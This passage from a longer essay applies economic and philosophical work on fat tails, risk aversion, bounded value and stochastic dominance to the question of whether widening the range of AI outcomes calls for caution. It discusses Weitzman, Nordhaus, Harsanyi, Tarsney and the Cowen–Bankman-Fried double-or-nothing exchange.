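As s increases, its likelihood multiplied by the exponential term at first shrinks, because larger values are so unlikely. The product then grows without limit, so the average is infinite. More evidence makes the likelihood fall faster, perhaps with the hundredth power of s, but the exponential term always overtakes it eventually. Disasters are too rare to supply many data points, so people learn mostly about the middle of a distribution from observations.

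To get a finite answer, Weitzman sets a minimum level of consumption, below which people die. He derives this from how much people would pay to avoid a small risk of death. If they value a life at λ times a year's consumption and γ is 2, the minimum is 1/(1 + λ) of today's consumption. Studies of individual risks suggest that λ is roughly 100, which makes the minimum about 1%. But for a threat to civilisation, λ has to represent something like the value of civilisation or of all life on Earth, which nobody has measured. The dismal theorem is that average marginal utility rises without limit as λ does, no matter how much evidence people have collected.

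In Weitzman's example of a 0.5% risk of a catastrophe that ends all life, the share of consumption people would give up to eliminate the risk depends heavily on λ. With γ = 2 and λ = 1,000, they would give up 83%.

| λ | Share of consumption worth giving up to avoid a 0.5% risk |
|---|---|
| 100 | 33% |
| 250 (Jones's figures for an individual life) | 56% |
| 1,000 | 83% |
| 10,000 | 98% |

### Nordhaus's reply

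The Yale economist William Nordhaus objected in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem needs conditions that many uncertain situations do not meet. He developed the objection in a discussion draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), where he showed that a fat tail is not enough to make the expected loss infinite.

His simplified version applies the fat tail to consumption itself. Suppose that each further halving of consumption is a quarter as likely as the one before. With γ = 2, each halving doubles the loss of utility, so each adds less to the expected loss than the one before, and the total is finite. With γ = 3.5, each halving makes the loss 5.7 times as large, which outweighs the drop in probability, so the expected loss is infinite. Weitzman gets an infinite expected loss with less risk aversion because he applies the fat tail to the logarithm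 of consumption. On a logarithmic scale, falling to a millionth of today's consumption is only twice as far as falling to a thousandth, so it is not that much less likely.

Nordhaus also rejects a utility function that falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society with such a function would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that might destroy the Earth, even if the chance of impact were one in 10^1,000,000. He thinks it more realistic to treat near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad, since societies tolerate tiny risks that would be ruinously expensive to remove.

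A further objection is that Weitzman's proof does not compare policies. An infinite expected loss is a reason for action only if some action reduces it. For example, if some asteroids were too large for anyone to deflect, they would increase the expected loss without changing what people should do about smaller ones.

Nordhaus then looks for evidence of tails as fat as the theorem requires. The record of ancient climates puts an upper limit, though a high one, on how strongly temperature responds to carbon dioxide. In two databases of historical collapses in consumption, severe collapses appear too rare for the theorem to apply. The published version, *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (Nordhaus, 2011), concludes that rare extremes deserve careful attention but that no universal rule determines when cost-benefit analysis is appropriate.

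Weitzman had anticipated the complaint about infinity. He wrote in 2009 that anyone can remove the infinity by limiting utility or cutting off the tail, but that the answer then depends on where they put the limit. Weitzman (2011) says he is far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular mathematics. His position and Nordhaus's are therefore closer than they look. Nordhaus is right that the infinity comes from assumptions nobody has to accept, but his finite alternative still needs a value for the worst case, and raising λ from 100 to 10,000 increases the recommended sacrifice from a third of consumption to nearly all of it.

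### From climate change to AI

Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among about half a dozen possible catastrophes other than climate change, along with pandemics, asteroids and nuclear proliferation. He thought none of them was as worrying as climate change, though he admitted this might be little more than intuition. His reasons for worrying less about two of them suggest a test for AI. Astronomers know a good deal about asteroids' orbits and how often they have hit the Earth. With genetically modified crops, countless combinations of genes have already gone through natural selection, and a modified plant is unlikely to outcompete the survivors.

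There is no record of how often superhuman AI causes disasters, and evolution has not tested anything like it. Nordhaus's evidence does not help much either, because ancient climates have no counterpart for AI, and a database of economic collapses can include only those that left someone to keep records. Learning about extremes from ordinary experience is therefore at least as hard for AI as for the climate.

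Weitzman's infinite loss does not apply so easily to AI. In his model, consumption can fall to a hundredth of today's level, then a ten-thousandth, and so on, with each stage far worse than the last. Human extinction can happen only once, and if being dead has a utility of zero, as in Jones's models, the loss is finite unless the lost future was infinitely valuable. If it was not, an infinite loss would have to come from futures worse than extinction.

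### Whether suffering can outweigh happiness

Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor, who work on suffering risks, have argued that superintelligent AI could cause suffering on a far greater scale than any in Earth's history, though they think it might also prevent such suffering. A civilisation that spread through space could run huge numbers of artificial minds without caring whether they suffered.

Some people who give priority to suffering also doubt that happiness can ever be as good as suffering is bad. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* describes a view on which people mainly act to satisfy bothersome needs and desires. If so, there may be no pleasure beyond perfect contentment. Some Epicureans held that pleasure can go no higher than the complete absence of pain. If these views are right, the most good AI could do would be to remove whatever is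 wrong with people's lives, while the harm it could do would keep growing with the number of minds and the intensity of their pain.

In *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness*, on the website Reducing Suffering, the suffering-focused writer Brian Tomasik considers whether engineers could build minds that run on degrees of bliss alone. He is unsure whether this is possible even in theory. Even if it is, he thinks humanity's robot descendants are unlikely to be altruistic enough to do it.

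The main reply is that human experience is a poor guide to what artificial minds could feel. Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, imagines computing hardware designed to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy, which he calls hedonium, and an equivalent for pain, dolorium. By default, he expects the two to be equally efficient. A deadly injury probably hurts more than an orgasm pleases because death prevents far more offspring than one sexual act is likely to add. But designers who set pleasure to its maximum would have no reason to copy that imbalance. For someone who weighs pleasure and pain equally, the future would then be good on balance if it contained moderately more hedonium than dolorium.

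A commenter on Shulman's post objected that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, so pleasure might be inherently harder to produce than pain. A reply in the thread was that evolution tied pain to damage, but artificial minds need not have that connection. In a separate response, Knutsson (2017) accepts that beings capable of more pleasure and pain than humans could be created, and focuses on Shulman's claims about efficiency, intensity and symmetry. Nobody has built hardware designed to produce either pleasure or pain, so these arguments are about which assumption to start from. Someone who knows nothing about the hardware can reasonably start by assuming that it could produce both equally efficiently, but this is weak evidence that it could.

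The moral question is separate, as Shulman acknowledges. Two people could agree on how intense a pain and a pleasure are but disagree about whether the pleasure makes up for the pain. Suppose a civilisation divides its resources between producing the greatest happiness and the greatest suffering. If the two count equally, the result is good as long as less than half goes to suffering. If suffering counts ten times as much, the limit is about 9%, and if it counts a thousand times as much, the limit is about 0.1%. A fixed multiple, however large, lowers the limit but does not make the downside infinite.

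Another commenter on Shulman's post suggested that the two extremes may tend to occur together. If powerful groups want to create vast amounts of happiness, their rivals have a reason to threaten vast amounts of suffering to extort resources from them. If nobody cares much about either, both may be rare. If the commenter is right, efforts to make the best outcomes of AI more likely could widen the range in both directions.

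### Whether good outcomes level off

If value keeps rising with resources, the upside may be as extreme as the downside. The philosophers Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) examine this possibility in *No Easy Eutopia*, using a scale where extinction is worth 0 and the best future humanity could realistically achieve is worth 1. A future is worth 0.5 if it is as good as a 50% chance of the best future and a 50% chance of extinction.

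They compare this best future with a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people at a time live free and wonderfully happy lives in the solar system. If value is proportional to resources, this utopia is worth almost nothing on their scale. Humanity could in principle reach about 20 billion galaxies, so even an ideal civilisation that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one part in 20 billion of the possible value. Someone who finds this absurd will think that value must level off at some point as resources grow.

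Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that it is surprisingly difficult to say where an upper limit on value should apply. Suppose it applies to the value of the whole universe. The universe probably contains many other civilisations, so humanity can change the total only slightly. Over such a small range, the value curve is almost straight, so value is still nearly proportional to the resources humanity uses. For value to level off in practice, the limit has to apply to the difference that humanity makes. But such a view can rank one option below another even when the lower-ranked option offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of overall goodness.

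They find limits on how bad things can get even harder to accept. If a terrible world were already close to the lower limit, no amount of added suffering could make it much worse. It could then be right to add galaxies of misery for a little happiness. This supports the claim that value has an upper limit but no lower one, though that claim also has an unwelcome consequence.

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare two hypothetical options, one focused on safety and the other on upside. The safety-focused option has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of the best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The upside-focused option has a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. The averages below combine these probabilities with the values Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest for three moral views, with dystopia treated as the worst realistic future.

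| Moral view | Common-sense utopia | Worst future | Safety-focused average | Upside-focused average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit in either direction | 0.0001 | −1 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Limits in both directions | 0.8 | −1 | 0.77 | 0.6 |
| Upper limit only | 0.8 | −10,000 | 0.77 | −999 |

On the view with only an upper limit, the upside-focused option is far worse than extinction. This is a powerful argument for caution, but it also applies beyond AI. Certain extinction would be preferable to a future with a 99.98% chance of being the best possible and a 0.02% chance of being the worst, because that future would have an average value of about −1. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that some views of this kind may favour extinction. Pettigrew reached a similar conclusion by giving extra weight to the worst outcomes, but here ordinary averaging is enough.

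A person who is unsure which of the three views is right has to put them on one scale, and the choice of scale can reverse the decision. If every view assigns 0 to extinction and 1 to the best future, the −10,000 dominates and the safety-focused option is by far the better choice. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it more plausible that the views agree about how bad a given amount of suffering is and disagree about the value of happiness. On that scale, the most is at stake if the view without limits is right, and the upside-focused option looks much better.

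### When the upside has no ceiling

Many discussions of AI treat extinction as the worst outcome and set no limit on the best one, which makes the upside larger than the downside. Suppose the cautious course is certain to produce an ideal civilisation in the Milky Way, worth 1 unit, and extinction is worth 0. The faster course has a 1 in 20 billion chance of producing an equally good civilisation in each of the 20 billion reachable galaxies, and otherwise leads to extinction. The two courses have the same average value. If the chance of success were 1 in 10 billion, the faster course would have twice the average value of the cautious one, even though it would almost certainly kill everyone. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that views like this can seem fanatical.

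The best futures may also be rare for reasons other than size. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may depend on several things all going right, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. In a simple version of their model, value is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average value is then about 0.03, and three-quarters of futures are worth less than 0.034, while the best one in a thousand are worth at least 0.48. In this model, the outcomes furthest from the average are good ones, as in the gamble with a 10% chance of 190.

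A companion essay, Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), warns against concluding that the best futures must be very unlikely. Few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, but aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. Treating the factors as independent and random is reasonable only if nobody is trying to get all of them right.

Weitzman's mathematics can also produce an unlimited upside. His fat-tailed distribution for the logarithm of consumption has an upper tail as well as a lower one, and γ determines which tail dominates expected utility. If γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling, as in Jones's models, but falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, so expected utility is minus infinity. If γ is below 1, utility has a floor but no ceiling, and expected utility is plus infinity. If γ is exactly 1, expected utility is usually finite. Lowering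 γ from 1.1 to 0.9 therefore changes the expected utility of the same uncertain future from minus infinity to plus infinity.

### When there is no average to preserve

If both tails are fat enough and value has no limit in either direction, the expected value may not exist. For example, one coin toss might decide whether the future will be good or bad, and a second coin might then be tossed until it lands heads. The size of the gain or loss starts at 2 and doubles each time the second coin lands tails. A gain of 2 has a probability of 1/4, a gain of 4 has a probability of 1/8, and so on, with the same probabilities for the losses.

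Each possible gain adds half a unit to the average, and each possible loss subtracts half a unit. If every gain is paired with the loss of the same size, the total is zero. The total rises without limit if two gains are counted for every loss, and falls without limit if two losses are counted for every gain. All three methods eventually count every outcome, and nothing about the gamble makes one order correct, so its average is undefined even though its gains and losses look perfectly balanced.

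Gathering more data would not solve the problem. The Cauchy distribution is a bell-shaped curve with tails so fat that it has no mean, and the average of a million random draws from it is as unpredictable as a single draw. If researchers simulated the future many times and averaged the results, the average could look stable for a while and then change sharply after one extreme result.

Two options can sometimes be compared even when their averages are undefined. If AI improved every possible outcome of the coin game by 100, it would clearly be worth having, even though neither the original game nor the improved one has an average. Nordhaus's point about policy applies here too, because people may be able to compare the effects of two courses of action without calculating the total value of either. But if the outcomes have no mean, a change to them cannot be described as a mean-preserving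 spread.

The number of reachable galaxies probably limits how good or bad the future can be, so the true average may well exist, but it would still depend on the limits. If the largest possible gain in the coin game is about a million and the largest loss is about a thousand, the average is +5. Swapping the two limits makes it −5. In both versions, the chance of gaining or losing more than a thousand is only about 1 in 2,000, so two forecasters could agree about nearly everything likely to happen and still disagree about whether the gamble is worth taking.

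## The argument that only the average counts

Diminishing returns, the permanence of extinction and the badness of extreme suffering all affect how good or bad an outcome is. Someone who has already included them in the value of each outcome may think that a wider range of outcomes gives no further reason for caution. On this view, two courses of action with the same average value are equally good, provided that the average exists, even if only one of them could lead to paradise or ruin.

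### Why a further penalty needs its own defence

Measuring outcomes by overall value already accounts for diminishing returns, so a further penalty for diminishing returns would count them twice. To justify any extra penalty, a chooser would have to claim that spread in value is bad in itself. Buchak's rule is the best-developed attempt to defend that claim.

Choosing by the average also needs a defence, and *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2018) reviews the two standard ones. The first is that over an endless series of independent choices, always picking the option with the highest average almost certainly beats any other policy. Most philosophers reject this argument because nobody makes infinitely many choices, and it is especially weak for extinction, which ends the series. The second is that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms of rationality, such as independence, acts as if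 they were maximising the average of some utility function.

But the axioms don't determine the utility function. Tarsney imagines someone who cares only about saving lives and values every life equally. It seems obvious that this person should prefer a 50% chance of saving 1,000 people to a 51% chance of saving 10. Yet someone whose utility rose with the first ten lives saved, and hardly at all after that, could choose the 51% chance without breaking any axiom. The axioms therefore allow an extreme dislike of spread in the number of lives saved.

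### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi closed much of this gap by considering the people affected. He assumed that each person ranks gambles by expected utility, as does whoever chooses for the group, and that the chooser is indifferent between two gambles if every member is. He proved that the chooser must then maximise the average of a weighted sum of the members' utilities. An impartial chooser gives everyone the same weight.

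A case with two people shows why. The numbers are their utilities, and a fair coin decides the result.

| Option | Heads | Tails | Each person's average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure thing | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Opposite fates | 10 and 0 | 0 and 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Shared fate | 10 and 10 | 0 and 0 | 5 | 20 or 0 |

Each person averages 5 under every option and is therefore indifferent between them, so the chooser must be indifferent too. Because the chooser also ranks gambles by averages, the value of two people having 5 each must be exactly halfway between the value of both having 10 and both having nothing. The same argument works for other numbers, so the value to the group rises in a straight line with the total.

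The shared fate has the same average total as the sure thing but a much wider spread. A chooser who rejected it because of the wider spread would be protecting two people from a gamble that neither of them minds. The two people's reluctance to take risks cannot justify rejecting it, because their utilities already reflect that reluctance.

Critics can reject one of the assumptions, such as independence, which Buchak's rule violates. The economist Peter Diamond accepted independence for individuals but objected in 1967 to imposing it on the group. He thought that if only one of two people can have some good, tossing a coin is fairer than simply giving it to one of them, although Harsanyi's theorem implies that these are equally good. Diamond's objection is strong, but it is about sharing chances fairly and doesn't support an aversion to spread. Someone who also cares about equal results will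 prefer a gamble in which both people get the good or neither does to one in which exactly one of them gets it, and the first gamble has the wider spread in the total.

### Bernoulli's hypothesis

Harsanyi's utilities come from people's choices between gambles, so they may not measure how well off people are. Suppose somebody prefers 5 units of well-being for certain to an even chance of 10 or 0. In expected-utility theory, the 5 units then have more than half the utility of the 10. If both people in the example have this preference, Harsanyi's chooser will prefer the sure thing too. His theorem therefore allows a group to dislike spread in well-being, but only if its members dislike it in their own lives.

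To conclude that only average well-being counts, one also has to assume that one gamble is better for a person than another exactly when it gives them more well-being on average. The philosopher John Broome named this assumption Bernoulli's hypothesis and examined it in *Weighing Goods* (1991). Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that people should judge gambles by how much the prizes are worth to them on average, instead of by the average prize.

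Broome finds the hypothesis plausible because of what it means to measure well-being in amounts. We can easily say that one life is better than another, but it is much harder to say what would make it twice as good. One natural answer is that it would be worth giving up the certainty of the other life for an even chance of either the better life or a life worth nothing. If this is what "twice as good" means, then someone who says that a prize is twice as good as a certain alternative, but refuses to give up that alternative for a slightly better than even chance of the prize, contradicts themselves.

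That answer is most convincing when there is no other way to measure the good. Pleasure, income and freedom have no common unit, so the gambles a person would accept may be the only guide to how they compare. But we can count lives and years directly. A birdwatcher who enjoys every new species equally also seems to know what "twice as much" means without considering any gambles. People who dislike a wide spread of outcomes can therefore accept Broome's account of well-being in general and still deny that it determines how to treat a gamble with lives.

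### Certain deaths and a chance of extinction

Suppose humanity must choose between the certain death of 800 million people and a 10% chance that all eight billion will die. The expected number of deaths is 800 million either way. If a lottery picks the 800 million, each person faces a 10% risk of death in both cases. People who care only about their own survival would be indifferent, so by Harsanyi's reasoning humanity should be indifferent too.

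Jones builds this argument into his models of AI. His planner treats the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. He notes at the end of his working paper that many people's instincts differ, and that treating extinction as worse could lower the acceptable risk in his models. That instinct might come from a dislike of spread, or from a belief that extinction is worse than eight billion separate deaths.

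Evidence about smaller disasters suggests that dislike of spread is not the main explanation. Economists use the term "catastrophe aversion" for a preference for a narrower spread of deaths when the average is the same. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2017) reviews studies from psychology, decision science and behavioural economics, and reports more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it. A version of the review published by ICSI, a French institute for industrial safety, describes the choice as between a major accident and many small accidents that each kill one person, with the same total deaths. Society survives in both cases, so the results are little guide to how people regard extinction, but they do count against the idea that nearly everyone objects to putting many lives at risk together.

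People can even have good reasons to prefer the wider spread. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed in 1980 that a preference for sharing risks equally can require it. Suppose one hazard is certain to kill a particular person and spare another, while a second hazard gives each of them an independent 50% risk of death. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases, but with the shared risk there is a 25% chance that both people die and a 25% chance that neither does.

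This is true of any two independent risks. If the risks are p and q, the chance that both people die is p × q. For a given sum of p and q, this product is largest when the two are equal. Making the risks more equal therefore raises the chance that both people die, and it raises the chance that nobody dies by the same amount. The expected number of deaths stays the same while the outcomes become more spread out, which is called a mean-preserving spread. Someone who always prefers to share risks more equally must accept this wider spread.

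This follows only if the deaths are independent. A lottery that killed exactly one of the two people would also give each a 50% risk, but with no spread in the number of deaths. Catastrophes usually threaten many people at once, and *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, 2018) addresses this complication. If the 800 million people who would certainly die all lived in one region, fairness would favour the 10% chance of extinction. If a lottery picked them from the whole world, everyone would face the same risk under either option, and Keeney's argument would favour neither.

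Rheinberger and Treich add that catastrophe aversion can conflict with people's concern for one another. For example, a couple who dread outliving each other may prefer a small chance of dying together to each having the same chance of dying alone. In the choice between 800 million deaths and a chance of extinction, the certain deaths would also leave billions of people in mourning.

### What extinction adds to the deaths

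The philosopher Derek Parfit gave a reason to treat extinction differently from other disasters that does not depend on disliking a wide range of outcomes. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though most people would say the opposite. The survivors of the first war could eventually rebuild, and civilisation might last for hundreds of millions of years, while the second war would prevent all the lives people could have lived in that time.

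If Parfit is right, the two options with 800 million expected deaths are not equally good. Suppose that humanity would otherwise have 80 billion more people, that each of their lives counts as much as a present one, and that the 800 million deaths would not change how many of them were born. Extinction would then mean the loss of 88 billion lives. A 10% chance of it means an average loss of 8.8 billion, eleven times the 800 million certain deaths. The averages would be equal if the chance of extinction were about 0.9%.

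Parfit's argument is therefore a powerful reason to avoid extinction, but it works by changing the average. It also depends on a moral claim that many people reject, that preventing future people from existing is a loss comparable to death. Someone who gives those people no weight can still think extinction is worse for other reasons, such as the loss of art, knowledge and whatever else earlier generations hoped to pass on. These losses also count toward the value of the outcome. Counting only averages doesn't lead to any particular policy, since Bostrom also relies on averages, mostly of years of life, to argue for accepting considerable risk from AI.

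### When a higher average wins at every level

Tarsney defends most of the conclusions of averaging with a weaker premise than Harsanyi's. His premise is that we should not choose a stochastically dominated option. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some level. For example, a ticket that pays $2 if a fair coin lands tails dominates a ticket that pays $1 if it lands heads. Both have the same chance of paying at least $1, but only the first can pay $2. Almost every theory of rational choice, including Buchak's, forbids choosing a dominated option.

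Risky options rarely dominate safe ones when considered alone. Suppose an action has an even chance of saving two lives or causing one death. On average it is better than doing nothing, but it has a lower chance of avoiding any loss of life, so it does not dominate. Tarsney includes everything else of value in the world, which the chooser cannot affect and knows little about. The options are then compared by total value, which is uncertain whichever one the chooser picks.

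If the action saves two lives, it lifts the total to a given level when everything else falls short of that level by up to two. If it costs a life, it drops the total below the level when everything else reaches it with less than one to spare. The range in which the action helps is twice as wide as the range in which it hurts. If the chooser's uncertainty about everything else covers thousands of lives, each unit of these neighbouring ranges is about equally likely, so the action raises the chance of reaching the level. If this holds for every level, the action dominates doing nothing.

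This holds only if extreme totals do not become unlikely too quickly. Under a bell curve, totals far below the middle become rarer so fast that the potential loss eventually outweighs the potential gain. The tails must be at least as heavy as those of an exponential distribution, where each equal step outward reduces the probability by the same proportion. In Tarsney's example, the chooser is 95% sure that the value of everything else is within 500 lives of some central value. An action with a 50% chance of causing one death has a positive average if its chance of saving two lives is above 25%, and it dominates doing nothing if that chance is above about 25.2%.

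The same calculation works for the choice between 800 million certain deaths and a chance of extinction. The figures below use the type of distribution in Tarsney's example. They count only people now alive, so the average number of deaths is the same for both options when the chance of extinction is 10%.

| 95% range for the value of everything else, in lives | Taking the chance dominates if extinction is less likely than | The certain deaths dominate if extinction is more likely than |
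|---|---|---|
| ±10 billion | 2.7% | 23.4% |
| ±100 billion | 9.0% | 11.1% |
| ±1 trillion | 9.9% | 10.1% |

In the last row, a chooser who would let 800 million people die rather than accept a 9.8% chance of extinction picks the option that is worse at every level. Even strong risk aversion does not justify that choice. A chooser this uncertain about the rest of the world may therefore decide based on spread only if the averages are nearly equal.

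When both averages are finite, one option can dominate another only if its average is higher. At a 10% chance of extinction the averages are exactly equal, so neither option dominates, however uncertain the rest of the world is. Tarsney's theory permits any option that nothing else dominates, so it permits choosing either the narrower range or the wider one. His result therefore limits how much of the average someone may give up to avoid a wider range, but it doesn't show that the width of the range is irrelevant.

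Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, calls it absurd to say that neither option is better whenever neither dominates the other, and prefers to use dominance as a backup when expected values fail. That seems reasonable, because without enough uncertainty about the rest of the world, Tarsney's theory allows someone to choose a 51% chance of saving 10 lives over a 50% chance of saving 1,000.

### Whether the rest of the universe should matter

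Tarsney thinks that anyone who cares about the total value of the world is uncertain enough for his result to apply. Nobody knows how many people and animals have lived on Earth, whether their lives were good on the whole, or how many other planets are inhabited. Cosmologists have also found no upper limit to the size of the universe. Under one of the priors they use, the probability of a given volume is inversely proportional to its five-thirds power, which gives a far heavier tail than an exponential distribution has.

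Many people will find it strange that the number of distant civilisations could affect whether we should take a risk with ours. Tarsney's argument also has less force for people who do not try to maximise the total value of the universe. He argues that it partly extends to people who care only about their family, village or nation. But an AI that killed everyone would destroy nearly everything such people care about, leaving little besides the past as a source of uncertainty independent of what the AI does.

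The uncertainty also has to be independent of the choice and its results, which is doubtful for some of the largest unknowns about AI. For example, if artificial minds can suffer, things could go worse on Earth, and other advanced civilisations may already contain more suffering. A bad result from AI would then be most likely when the rest of the universe was also worse than expected.

### Double or nothing with the world

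Someone who considers only the average outcome seems bound to keep taking favourable bets until everything is gone. The economist Tyler Cowen raised this problem with Sam Bankman-Fried in January 2022, ten months before FTX failed. In *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (Conversations with Tyler, 2022), Bankman-Fried says he feels very strongly that a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare. Cowen then proposes a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance that everything disappears, and asks whether he would keep playing.

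| Rounds | Chance that anything is left | Earths if so | Average number of Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 1 in 840 | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 50 | 1 in 420 trillion | 1.1 quadrillion | 2.69 |

Bankman-Fried asked whether the two Earths would be in separate universes, since otherwise people from the first might have settled the second anyway. He also wondered how anyone could know the odds were real, but he was willing to consider the pure hypothetical. When Cowen suggested the game would end in nonexistence, Bankman-Fried replied that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

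Cowen's blog reprinted the exchange as *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (Marginal Revolution, 2024). By then, a court had convicted Bankman-Fried of defrauding FTX's customers, and he received a 25-year sentence, as Confino (2024) reports in *Nate Silver charts the course of risk-taking*. The objection to averaging has to rest on the game itself, not on his crimes, because judging gambles by their average outcome doesn't justify taking other people's money.

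Defenders of averaging can point out that maximizing the average does not mean playing forever. Playing forever leaves no chance of survival, so its average is zero, and any plan to stop is better. But stopping after 51 rounds has a higher average than stopping after 50, and so on without end, so no stopping point is best. Someone who planned to stop after 50 rounds would still almost certainly destroy the world.

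A better reply is that a second Earth may not double the value. If it adds less than about 96% of the first Earth's value, refusing the first bet has the higher average value. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns a fixed group of people and the game creates new ones. Cowen could change the game so that it doubled the utility of everyone already alive. But in Harsanyi's sense, a prize has twice the utility of someone's present life only if they would accept an even chance of death to get it. Hardly anyone can think of such a prize, so it is hard to trust an intuition that the bet would be wrong if one existed.

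This reply works less well when the odds improve. With a 90% chance of winning each round, refusing is justified only if a second Earth would add less than about 11% of the value of the first. Putting a ceiling on value makes the player stop eventually, but possibly not soon enough. If the total could never exceed the value of 100 Earths, a player in Cowen's original game would keep playing until reaching 64 Earths, which takes six wins in a row and carries a 98% chance of extinction.

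Refusing bets like these also has a drawback. Imagine a game in which each round has a 0.1% chance of ending the world and otherwise makes the future ten times as good. Turning down the first round looks timid, but someone who plays 10,000 rounds has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of survival. To avoid that result, a player must at some point turn down a tenfold improvement because of a 0.1% risk. Beckstead and Thomas call the policy of always accepting such bets recklessness, and trace further problems with it when payoffs have no limit, including versions of the St Petersburg paradox that Cowen mentioned. The trade-off applies to theories that penalise spread as well as to averaging, so the double-or-nothing game is weaker evidence against averaging than it seems.

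Tarsney's rule avoids the worst of the recklessness, since no prize, however large, makes a gamble obligatory if the chance of winning is too small. But it may still require some rounds of Cowen's game. With the type of distribution in Tarsney's example, a 51% chance to double what one has is obligatory as long as the stake is below about 3% of the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the distribution) for the value of everything else. If that range were worth 1,000 Earths, a player would have to accept five rounds, with a 3.5% chance of surviving them all, so people who find Cowen's game horrifying will not find this result much better.

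They may object to endangering people without their consent, a reason unrelated to averages or spread. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh raised this objection about the mountaineer, and it also applies to Cowen's game, even at excellent odds. *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discusses how a rule against killing innocent people applies to actions that only risk killing them.

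Bankman-Fried himself said that infinite values make expected values behave badly in ways that nobody has resolved. The problem can arise even when every possible outcome is finite. Wilkinson, in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argues that the evidence plausibly supports a distribution for the future's value that has no defined average. Someone who relied on expected value alone could then never say that one real option was better than another. Dominance can still rank some of these options, which is one of Tarsney's reasons for preferring it.

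Bankman-Fried's doubt about the odds matters most in practice. A 51% chance of doubling is only one percentage point above break-even. If the true chance were 49%, each round would lower the average by 2%, and a player with only one world to bet could not discover the mistake by trial and error. Estimates of the risk from AI differ by far more than one percentage point, so even someone who cares only about averages has good reason to refuse any bet on the world that offers so small an advantage.

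## Whether the average stays the same when the range widens

People who judge AI only by its average outcome still have to work out what that average is, and a change that makes outcomes more varied often changes the average too. The average can fall or rise, depending on how the harms and benefits arise.

### When harm grows faster than the shock

Nassim Taleb calls something fragile if the harm it suffers grows faster than the shock that causes it. Hitting a wall once at 50 miles an hour is far worse for a driver than hitting it ten times at 5. When something is fragile, more variable shocks do more damage on average, even if the average shock stays the same size.

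Suppose attackers use AI to disable hospital computer systems, and repair teams can restore 100 systems a day. An attack on 1,000 systems takes ten days to repair. On average 500 systems are out of service during that time, so the total loss is 5,000 system-days. A bigger attack disables more systems and lengthens the average wait for repair, so the loss grows with the square of the attack's size. If an attack has an even chance of hitting 200 systems or 1,800, its average size is still 1,000, but the average loss is 8,200 system-days, 64% more.

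The average damage has risen because the range of attack sizes has widened, even though the average attack size is unchanged. The mathematics is the same as for a concave utility function, except that the curve describes how hospitals and repair teams cope with attacks rather than anyone's preferences. Even someone who minds every lost system-day equally should therefore expect more damage on average.

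Harm does not always speed up in this way. If the country had only 1,000 such systems, the larger attack could disable at most 1,000, and the average loss would be 2,600 system-days, about half the loss from an attack that was certain to hit 1,000. Wider variation lowers the average outcome only where bigger shocks overwhelm people's ability to respond, and it can raise the average where the damage has already reached its maximum.

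### When people can drop the failures

A financial option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price. If the share price rises, the holder gains, and if it falls, the holder can decline to buy and lose only the fee paid for the option. Options are therefore worth more when the share price varies more. Research often works the same way, because people can keep the successes and abandon the failures.

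Suppose a laboratory uses AI to design ten drugs whose benefits follow a bell curve with an average of zero. The best of the ten will have an average benefit of about 15 if the standard deviation is 10, and about 31 if it is 20. Patients receive only the best drug, so they gain from the wider range even though the typical drug is useless in both cases.

This works only if the laboratory discovers the failures before they do serious harm. Suppose each new AI product is equally likely to succeed or fail, and a failure would normally do as much harm as a success does good. Its developer withdraws most failures before they do any harm, but discovers the rest only after they are in use everywhere, when they do ten times the normal harm.

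| Share of failures missed | Average if products are worth +50 or −50 | Average if products are worth +100 or −100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 50 |
| 5% | 12.5 | 25 |
| 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | −25 | −50 |

Doubling the range doubles the average gain if the developer misses fewer than 10% of failures, and doubles the average loss if it misses more. Someone who knew only that AI products were becoming more variable could not tell whether the average would rise or fall.

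Drug candidates, computer programs and mathematical proofs fit the option model well, because people can check each one before relying on it. A single AI model that hospitals, banks and power companies all use is closer to Taleb's description, since one flaw could disable them all at once and leave too few people to make repairs. Many AI systems have both features. A company can test a new model and withdraw it, but millions of people may depend on it within weeks of its release.

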